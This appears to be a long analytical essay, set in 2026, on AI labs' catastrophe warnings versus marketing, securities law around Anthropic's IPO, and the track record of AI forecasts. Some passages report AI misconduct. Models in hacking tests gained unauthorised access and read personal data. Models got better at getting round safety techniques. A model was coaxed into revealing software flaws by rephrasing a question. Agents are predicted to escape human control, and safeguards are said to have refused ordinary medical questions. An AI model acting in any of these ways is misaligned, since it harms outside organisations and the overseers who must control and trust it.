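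Anthropic filed confidentially for its IPO on 1 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The next day it gave about 150 more organisations access to the model (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and later that month it released a version with safeguards to the public. Marcus saw this as proof that the scare had achieved its purpose. It also matches what Anthropic had said in April it would do, though two months was a short time to make a supposedly dangerous model safe.

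### Warnings from before the companies, and from outside them

Warnings of AI catastrophe began before the labs needed customers. Joy published his essay in 2000. According to New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, in 2010 Yudkowsky deleted a post about a future AI that would torture people who had not helped to create it, and said the idea had given members of his online forum nightmares. Early in 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* uses the quotation to argue that the executives meant what they said. The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

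A company can make use of a long-held belief. Musk's fear of AI helped OpenAI raise its first money. But he already had that fear and was donating to a charity, so this was not advertising in the usual sense.

People with no product to sell have given the same warnings. Bengio testified to the US Senate about AI's dangers twice in 2023, and Hinton left Google that year to speak freely. Vinsel could answer that alarming forecasts bring professors attention and grants. That applies less to Hinton, who was 75 and already famous. The professors' agreement is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't explain why a company chooses to publicise it.

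Anthropic's support for SB 53, a Californian law on AI transparency, weakens Sacks's version of the charge. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, the company backed the law only after legislators had exempted all but the largest labs. A company trying to crush start-ups with regulation would have wanted the law to cover them.

### What safety positions have cost Anthropic

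In late February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after Amodei refused to remove safeguards from its model. The label shut the company out of military work. Anthropic sued, and by June a judge had let the ban stand. That month the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers.

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic took both offline until 1 July. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) traces the order to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had reportedly got one of the models to reveal information about software flaws by rephrasing a question, and had taken the result to the White House. Anthropic called the problem minor and said that rival models would give the same answers without any rephrasing. Dozens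 of security executives signed a letter supporting Anthropic. The company had spent April explaining how dangerous such abilities were, and it was now arguing that this example was ordinary. The two positions are compatible, but the earlier publicity probably made the second harder to argue.

The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* concludes that Anthropic's safety position did the company real harm and that calling it a hypocrite is a mistake. The harm is easier to identify than whether Anthropic lost or gained overall. The Pentagon dispute was over limits on military use, not warnings of catastrophe, and revenue grew by 58% in the month after it began. SAN suggests that the military ban might put off some investors and attract others. Still, Amodei could not have known in February that sales would rise so sharply, so his refusal was a real risk.

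Warnings can also make a whole industry unpopular. Platformer cites a survey in which most American voters thought AI was advancing too fast. In April 2026, after a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". His chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told OpenAI's staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that "our positive message will win over time". She evidently did not think fear was the best way to sell AI, although Altman had called it "incredible marketing". Amodei, in a reply reprinted by Willison (2026), denied that warnings were the main cause of public distrust. He blamed decades of suspicion of companies and governments, and said AI firms would win trust by curing cancer rather than by promising to.

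### Telling a warning from an advertisement

A friend of Marcus's, quoted in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, thought that outsiders could not separate real concern from marketing. A single warning is weak evidence of sincerity, because sincere and cynical companies would both issue one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a sincere company would warn and a 60% chance that a cynical one would. Someone who began with even odds should then be only 60% confident that a company that warns is sincere. If the company keeps warning after losing government contracts, which a sincere one might do 70% of the time and a cynical one 20%, that confidence rises to 84%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why behaviour under pressure matters more than the first announcement.

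September 2026 was a small test, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares. Anthropic, which was closer to selling, released updated models and stressed convenience. Its safeguards would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI limited the most powerful hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos, and warned that the safeguards might interrupt ordinary users. OpenAI executive Dean Ball predicted that AI agents would escape human control and pay for their own computing.

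If alarm were the best way to sell shares, Anthropic should have sounded more alarmed than OpenAI. Marcus's sequence of scare, hype and release would explain Anthropic's change of tone, but so would customers' complaints about needless refusals. OpenAI's caution is harder to dismiss as a show, because it restricted its own staff's use of Astra in August, weeks before the public announcement.

Outsiders can also check whether a company's mistakes all point the same way. A sincere company should sometimes understate a danger, while one that uses fear to advertise should err mostly towards making its product look powerful, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4 puzzle. Anthropic made some of its claims about Mythos easier to check later by publishing cryptographic hashes for software flaws it could not yet safely describe. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it can later prove that the text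 existed. Once the software is repaired, anyone can compare the full descriptions with the hashes and judge how serious the flaws were.

Private pitches to investors may be the most useful evidence. If warnings are meant to raise money, they should feature prominently there, because the company chooses what to mention. The published parts of Anthropic's 2023 pitch focused on customers and on a lead that rivals might never close, not on catastrophe. This is limited evidence against the view that the warnings are marketing, since most of the presentation remains private. A prospectus is a weaker test because companies must list risks in it.

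## What must a company say about AI when it sells shares to the public?

A company that sells shares to the public has to put its claims about AI in a prospectus, and it can owe buyers money for a false statement there even if the error was unintentional. Lab leaders can say almost anything about AI in an essay or on a stage, and they choose what to show investors in a private pitch. Two AI companies went public in 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, did so in June after absorbing his lab xAI in February, and Anthropic followed in November.

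### Talk before the sale

The main rules come from the Securities Act, which Congress passed in 1933 after the stock market crash of 1929. A company may not offer shares to the public until it has filed a registration statement with the SEC. For an IPO this is the S-1, and the prospectus is its main part. The SEC reads "offer" broadly enough to cover publicity that never mentions shares but could stir up interest in them. Lawyers call a breach of this rule "gun-jumping". A buyer who sues within a year and proves a breach can return the shares for the purchase price plus interest.

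After the filing, executives may talk to investors, but written sales material has to meet strict conditions, and the company can't sell shares until the registration takes effect. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) repeats the ban on early sales and adds that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor vouched for the document, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

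A company can legally make some statements before its public filing. SEC Rule 135 allows a short notice of a planned offering, and Anthropic (2026) published one on 1 June, when it confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The notice gave no price or number of shares and said it was not an offer to sell. A company may also keep publishing the factual information it normally gives customers. Statements made more than 30 days before the public filing are also generally allowed if they do not mention the offering.

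Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October. A company that first submits a confidential draft must wait at least 15 days after the public filing before starting its roadshow, the round of presentations to investors. According to Willison, Anthropic began its roadshow on 10 November, 15 days later.

Anthropic's leaders kept talking about AI in the meantime. Three days after the June notice, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro published a post about AI that improves itself, which Fortune (2026) reported as a call for an industrywide pause. In September Dario Amodei argued in an essay for slowing the most advanced models, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The same month an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that the labs were "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* Primack (2026)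 reported in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that the listing was still likely in 2026.

Anthropic's lawyers could probably accept this because the talk was about AI policy, not shares, and Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years. A chief executive who suddenly began praising the company's prospects that summer would have taken a bigger risk.

### Google's interview in Playboy

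In April 2004, about a week before Google filed for its IPO, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave an interview to Playboy. The magazine printed it in its September issue, which came out in mid-August, days before the shares went on sale. The founders routinely gave interviews, but a cheerful one published just before a share sale looks a lot like an advertisement for the shares.

Google dealt with the problem by reprinting the whole interview as an appendix to its prospectus. The prospectus, for which Google was legally responsible, therefore included Brin's hope that people would one day have all the world's knowledge connected directly to their minds. Google denied that it had broken the law, but it warned in an added risk factor that if a court disagreed, the company might have to buy back the shares it sold in the IPO at their original price for up to a year.

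This protected buyers against a fall in the price at no extra cost. Google sold the shares at $85 and they closed above $100 on the first day, so buyers had no reason to return them. If the price had halved, the interview could have cost Google hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Liability for facts and forecasts

If the registration statement for an IPO is wrong about something that matters to investors, or leaves out a fact they need, buyers can recover their losses from the company without proving that anyone lied. Directors, the executives who sign the statement and the banks that sell the shares are also liable, unless they can show that they checked it carefully. Outside an offering, an investor normally has to prove that the speaker knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

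In 1995 Congress protected listed companies from investors' lawsuits over forecasts, provided that the company labels them as forecasts and gives specific reasons why they might not come true, so nearly every earnings call opens with a legal warning. Tesla's shareholders sued over Musk's statements about self-driving cars, and in 2024 a federal judge dismissed their complaint, partly because of this protection. Congress excluded IPOs from the protection, reasoning that buyers know least about a company that is new to the market.

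| Where the claim appears | What an investor has to prove | Does the 1995 law protect forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| IPO prospectus | An important fact was false or missing | No |
| IPO roadshow video | The same, but the seller can answer that it took reasonable care | No |
| Pitch for a private funding round | The speaker knew the claim was false or was reckless | No |
| Earnings call of a listed company | The speaker knew the claim was false or was reckless | Yes, with suitable warnings |

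Two court rulings explain much of the wording in a modern prospectus. In 2015 the Supreme Court decided that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out wrong, though a company can still be liable if it hides facts that undermine the opinion. Lawyers therefore often write "we believe". In 2021 an appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company for warning that security flaws could harm its business without disclosing that it had already found one. Careful companies now disclose when a risk they warn about has already occurred.

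### 69,800 words of risk

Anthropic described its risks in 69,800 words, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, and reading them would take about five hours. The quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and Meta used 15,600. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, while SpaceX used 38 pages out of more than 250. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies IPOs, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

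The length of a company's risk warnings is a poor measure of how worried it is. A buyer can sue over a risk the company left out but would be very unlikely to win a case over too many warnings, so lawyers have a strong incentive to add more.

The most quoted sentence in Anthropic's SEC filing is 61 words long, and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints it in full. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and by researchers, regulators and others, that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence covers only systems that people develop or run without appropriate safeguards, and it singles out misuse, weapons and a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic does not say whether its management shares the concern or how likely the disaster is. The sentence would hold up in almost any lawsuit because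 it reports only that people have raised concerns, which is certainly true.

The passages about past events are more informative. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company also wrote that its models have got better at getting round some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result".

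The filing presents every danger as a danger to Anthropic's business. Nolan quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. His register of 103 harms includes people wrongly flagged by a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and doctors whose skills declined as they relied on software. He notes that the filing never mentions this loss of skill. His complaint is really about the law, which requires companies to disclose only risks to investors, and he proposes that Anthropic publish a second document about risks to the public.

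### AI that speeds up AI

Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a blogger who follows AI labs closely, calls "closing the loop" the core of the business plan. Closing the loop means using AI to build better AI, which then helps build the next model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

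The risk section describes the dangers of the same activity. AI might improve "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as Ortutay quotes it, and badly behaved models could undermine the safety research they are doing. The filing discloses that Anthropic's business suffers if the plan fails and that its safeguards may not keep up if the plan succeeds, but a reader has to put the two parts together to see the conflict.

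Anthropic's leaders had been much more specific elsewhere. In May, Clark said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). According to the June post, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

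The claims in the roadshow video were bolder than those reporters quoted from the filing. In the video, Tom Brown, another co-founder, explains "compute multipliers", improvements that let Anthropic train the same model with less computing power. A 4x multiplier cuts the computing a model needs from 100 units to 25, or lets 100 units do the work of 400. Multipliers compound, so a 4x and a 2x improvement together give 8x. Brown says that Claude "will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself", which would make them arrive faster and faster. Earlier, as an example of how Anthropic uses chips from several makers, he says that one of its models got Claude running on a new type of chip in three days, a job that used to take dozens of engineers several months.

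The bolder tone fits the table of liabilities, because the company has slightly more legal protection for what it says in a video than for what it says in the prospectus. But a video is a short sales pitch, and Brown would probably have sounded more confident than a document written by lawyers, whatever the liability rules.

### What the leaders said elsewhere

Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In September, Ortutay reports, he warned that in six months to a year an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic's filing refers to "concerns" instead of giving these numbers.

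Mills calls Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in history, while Mowshowitz thinks the company played the danger down and tried to sound as normal as possible. They reach different conclusions because the filing is extreme compared with other prospectuses but mild compared with what Amodei says in public. It leaves out Amodei's estimate of the danger, but investors who follow the news could easily find it.

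Speeches also had some influence on the filing. Once Amodei had published a figure, leaving catastrophe out of the prospectus would have led people to ask why he told the public more than he told shareholders. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic also warns that its own statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation". If one of its models causes serious harm, a victim's lawyer could quote the essays to show that the company knew of the risk.

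The commentary site The State of AI argues that Anthropic could talk about extinction with little consequence until it had to write about it under legal liability. This is true of claims about what the models can do, but less true of warnings, since lawyers encourage those.

Amodei's opinions have become a risk factor. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that its executives' statements have drawn criticism from powerful politicians and could lead to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic listed investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions about its staff as possible consequences, but told investors that it expects to keep speaking out. The filing does not name President Trump, who mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September, but it covers the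 fight over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Fewer companies would make that kind of promise if shareholders could vote out the management. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general votes, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. A buyer who dislikes what the company has written can sell the shares or, if the filing was false, sue.

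### The largest IPO so far

*Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) reports that Anthropic first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share and then sold at $83. It sold about 980 million shares and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by as much as 34% on 19 November, the first day of trading, and closed just above $97. Buyers made a paper gain of almost $14 billion on a day when the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows. The warnings in the 93 pages did not stop investors from paying more than the company had first asked.

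The price also shows why the lawyers were careful. If the shares fell to $50 after it emerged that an important statement in the filing was false, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, less any part of the fall that Anthropic proved had other causes. For 980 million shares, that comes to about $32 billion, roughly a quarter of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had on hand before the IPO.

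Stan reports that Anthropic's accounts show a loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The figure is correct but easy to misread, because much of the loss came from a one-off charge. Mowshowitz explains that the company had borrowed with notes that investors could exchange for shares. When the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count that increase in debt as a loss. By his reckoning, Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

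Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its IPO for ordinary investors, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. The offering broke the record for the largest IPO, which SpaceX had held since June. Goldman Sachs led both offerings. Parekh (2026), a former Goldman employee, writes in *AI* that the bank is also leading OpenAI's.

OpenAI had also filed a confidential draft by June, and Axios expected its S-1 to be public before Anthropic set a price. That did not happen, and in November OpenAI was planning to list in 2027. The same week, Stan reports, Sam Altman told Semafor that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply. A remark about demand for shares is closer to gun-jumping than a remark about superintelligence.

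### AI washing

AI washing means telling investors or customers that a product uses AI when it does not, or overstating what the AI does. The SEC brought its first cases over AI washing in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, claimed that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, but the SEC found that it did not. Global Predictions of San Francisco called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser but could not support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

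Later cases involved much more money or larger companies. In June 2024 the SEC accused the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up, of defrauding investors of at least $21 million by inventing customers and making false claims about the company's AI. In January 2025 it brought its first such case against a listed company, Presto Automation, which sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but people had to step in on the great majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's poor finances and its cooperation.

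In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that Nate's AI could complete purchases on any shopping website by itself. Prosecutors allege that the software completed practically none of them, and that workers in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. The accusation is much more serious than the one against Delphia, and each of the two criminal charges carries up to 20 years in prison.

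All of these cases concern what the software did at the time. Regulators could prove them from records, as Nate's investors could have done if they had seen the orders coming in. It is far harder to punish an executive who says that a machine will be cleverer than people in five years, because a prosecutor would have to show that the speaker didn't believe it. Private investors have tried to go further. In June 2025 Apple shareholders sued the company, alleging that it had overstated how soon its assistant Siri would get advanced AI features. The 1995 law helps to protect Apple because it is a listed company.

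### Can a warning be an illegal agreement?

Forecasts can also cause trouble under competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors. If the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly, customers would be paying the same price for less capable products.

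American law forbids such agreements even when the parties have good intentions. But the subscribers have to prove that an agreement existed, and competitors who say similar things in public have not necessarily made one. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour alone is not enough to start such a case. Public statements can still be risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used an earnings call to signal to its only rival how the two could stop competing on price. Unlike private subscribers, the Commission could act against an invitation that nobody had accepted.

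The subscribers' case looks weak on the public evidence. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that the labs could discuss safety, which suggests that he thought they could not yet legally agree. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing makes clear that the company will not slow down alone. A judge might find the case stronger if the companies' private messages showed that they had agreed on a pace.

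### More accurate, or more guarded?

Disclosure law improves what companies say about the present. It gave Anthropic more reason to collect its security incidents, court cases and $750 billion in computing commitments in one document, and buyers of its shares can sue if that document is wrong. For forecasts, the law mostly makes companies say less. In its filing, Anthropic replaced Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% with a sentence about concerns, which nobody can later check against events.

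In 2020 and 2021 hundreds of private companies got round these rules by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company that exists only to buy another business. Their lawyers believed that the 1995 legal protection for forecasts covered mergers, so most of the companies published revenue forecasts for several years ahead, which companies in ordinary IPOs almost never do. *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) found that only about 35% of the companies met or beat their forecasts. In 2024 the SEC made clear that the protection did not apply.

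Some of the errors may come from the kind of company that chose a SPAC, since many had little revenue and could not have held an ordinary IPO. The comparison is also incomplete, because nobody knows how accurate forecasts in ordinary IPOs would have been. But the companies made more forecasts when they felt safe from liability, and most of those forecasts were too high. Liability probably protects investors by keeping bad forecasts out of the prospectus, but it would also keep out cautious ones, such as Anthropic's prediction to private investors of $70 billion in revenue by 2028, which already looked low by late 2026.

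Large investors still get forecasts, because analysts at the banks that run an IPO usually discuss their estimates with big funds by telephone. Before Facebook's IPO in 2012, the banks' analysts cut their revenue estimates and told only their large clients. Morgan Stanley later paid $5 million to settle a Massachusetts case over its role. Ordinary investors did not get those calls. In an IPO, they have the prospectus, which contains no forecast, and what the chief executive has said on stage.

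## How accurate were the forecasts?

Forecasts made on stage rarely include both a date and a measurable outcome, and listeners need both to check them. Masayoshi Son's forecast of a chip with an IQ of 10,000 had a date but no measurable outcome, and Mark Zuckerberg's claim that superintelligence was "now in sight" had neither. Stating a probability also helps listeners judge whether the speaker's confidence was justified.

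In 1950, the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score the accuracy of weather forecasts. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that number and the probability the forecaster gave, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

If a speaker gives each of two events a 90% chance and only one happens, the squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for the event that happened and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for the one that didn't, an average of 0.41. Someone who says 50% about everything averages 0.25 without knowing anything. A speaker who always says 90% must be right more than 70% of the time to average less than that.

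### Eleven forecasts

Some forecasters grade their own predictions, which means they also decide what counts as a partial hit. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a list of predictions with dates as late as 2050, and he has reviewed them every year since, starting with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). The State of AI Report, which the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes each year, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The venture capitalist Tunguz gave himself 7.85 out of 10 for 2025, including 0.6 of a point for "The IPO market rips", in a year with 46 software IPOs, compared with 126 technology IPOs at the 2021 peak.

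The table lists forecasts that reached business audiences, with the speaker's interest and the outcome as of December 2026.

| Speaker | Venue | Forecast | Interest at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | A book he had promoted at an investor conference | 172 statements about 2009 | Books, talks, later paid courses | 30% to 42% true or mostly true |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | The same book | 105 statements about 2019 | The same | About 24% true or mostly true |
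| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Business conference, Toronto | "People should stop training radiologists now" | Worked part-time for Google | Wrong |
| Vinod Khosla, 2019 | Start-up event, Toronto | Radiologists obsolete in ten years | Invests in technology companies | Due in 2029 |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | X, and an interview with the head of Norway's state investment fund | AI smarter than any single human in 2025 | Was raising money for xAI | Mostly wrong |
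| Jim Covello, 2024 | Goldman Sachs research | AI not built to solve complex problems | Bank earns from trading either way | Wrong about the problems, open on the cost |
| State of AI Report, 2024 | Annual report | An open model will beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning | Publisher invests in AI start-ups | Right, about three months later |
| Business press, November 2024 | News sites and agencies | AI progress is slowing | Subscriptions | Right about one method, wrong about AI overall |
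| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | His company sells coding tools | Late at Anthropic, unproven elsewhere |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | Online | No system will do more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025 | Newsletter and books | Right |
| Eric Schmidt, 2025 | Interview | AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year | Invests in AI companies | Roughly right |

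### Kurzweil's record

By Kurzweil's own count, 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were correct, or 127 of 147 by another count. He said he had begun studying the pace of technology because companies often fail by releasing a good product at the wrong time. His vision also supported a business, Singularity University, which he co-founded and which charged executives $15,000 for a nine-day course, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*.

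In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers marked 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group marked 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. The groups differed partly because the wording was vague. One reader may take "common" to mean "available in shops" and another "in most homes".

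The count also depends on how one divides the text into statements. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, although the second was only a prediction that local roads would stay much the same. Even so, Armstrong thought 30% was far better than chance because most of the statements were so specific.

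Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. They judged about 24% true or weakly true and half plainly false. They all agreed on five predictions about virtual reality, which they judged false. One was that virtual touch would be so convincing that people would often prefer to meet in virtual reality. Kurzweil also expected computers to use carbon nanotube chips, but they still run on silicon. He did better on software, including neural networks, speech recognition and live translation, which few people expected in 1999.

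Some of Ray Kurzweil's misses were early rather than wrong. His forecasts that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely arguably came true for a while in 2020, but because of a pandemic. Even if he was usually right about the direction and ten years early, his forecasts were of little use to investors, who have to get the timing right. His best-known forecast, that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, is not due yet. It seemed extreme in 1999, but several lab leaders now give similar or earlier dates.

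### Radiologists and programmers

In autumn 2016, Hinton spoke at a conference on machine learning and business run by the Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme at the University of Toronto. He was then dividing his time between the university and Google, according to the university's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence*. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down, and called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them in five years, then added that "it might be ten years", as Data Skeptic quotes him. Most retellings leave out the ten years. The economist Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage disagreed with him.

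Gans separates Hinton's prediction about what machines would be able to do from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was clearly bad. Ten years later, radiologists are thriving, and a doctor who began the training in 2017 would have qualified years ago and found plenty of work. The prediction is harder to judge, because software reads some kinds of scan very well, but a radiologist also has to combine the scan with the patient's history and discuss it with other doctors. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton later said he had thought too narrowly about image analysis and had been too quick. He now says AI makes radiologists more efficient and accurate.

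Hinton gave no probability, but "completely obvious" suggests at least 95%, and a wrong forecast made at 95% scores 0.90. Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made a similar claim at another of the Lab's events in 2019. He said that anyone still practising in ten years would be "killing patients every day" (Dworetzky 2019). That forecast cannot be scored until 2029.

Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would write 90% of code was much closer to the truth, but he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. He also said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within twelve months, and the word "may" makes that forecast almost impossible to disprove. In September 2025, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade the 90% forecast, and it gave an F, based on surveys suggesting that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use.

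In autumn 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast of AI writing 90% of code was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked if he meant all its code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote nearer 50% of the code the company adopted. The share was close to 90% only if one also counted scripts that people ran once and threw away. Redwood read the forecast as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, so the miss has a Brier score of 0.42, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. Redwood itself expected Anthropic to need 9 to 15 months.

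The forecast was about right. Ten months after it was made, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. In June, however, Anthropic's published figure was more than 80%. At Google, the share of new code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. For the whole industry, Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* cites an analysis of 4.2 million developers, which found that AI wrote 26.9% of production code in early 2026, up from 22% the quarter before.

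Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concludes that Amodei was nearly right after twelve months, although the commentator had expected the forecast to fail. It argues that AI probably wrote 90% of all new lines of code by then, because people were using it to make programs that nobody would otherwise have written. This is compatible with the 26.9%. If programmers write 100 lines as before and AI adds 900 lines of small personal tools, AI's share is 90% although it has replaced nobody. The share of code is therefore a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over.

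### The slowdown reports of November 2024

On 9 November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Within days Reuters and Bloomberg published similar reports, and Bloomberg added that Google and Anthropic were also having trouble with their new models. Marcus said the news confirmed that language models had reached diminishing returns. Altman wrote on X that "there is no wall".

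The reporters were mostly right about the facts. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it disappointed many users. But the reports were only about training larger networks on more text. OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model, and some of the coverage mentioned this. Many readers still concluded that AI as a whole was slowing down.

Six weeks later OpenAI announced o3, its next reasoning model. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to 24%, then to about 41% by the end of 2025. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and a year later several earned full marks.

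Altman had an obvious interest in denying the slowdown, but he was right. The reporters had spoken to people inside the labs, but researchers who had worked on a disappointing model could describe its results better than they could predict what their colleagues would do next. Covello's argument at Goldman Sachs that summer was weaker than theirs because he expected AI to remain unable to solve complex problems.

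### Famous open problems

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported forecasts from 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which people had solved one. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help solve it, by 2040. A quarter put the chance below 30%.

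In September 2026 OpenAI's AI agents solved the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at a dinner the night before he heard the news asked him whether this was still several years away. A week earlier, forecasters had expected it in 2035, according to a comment reprinted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

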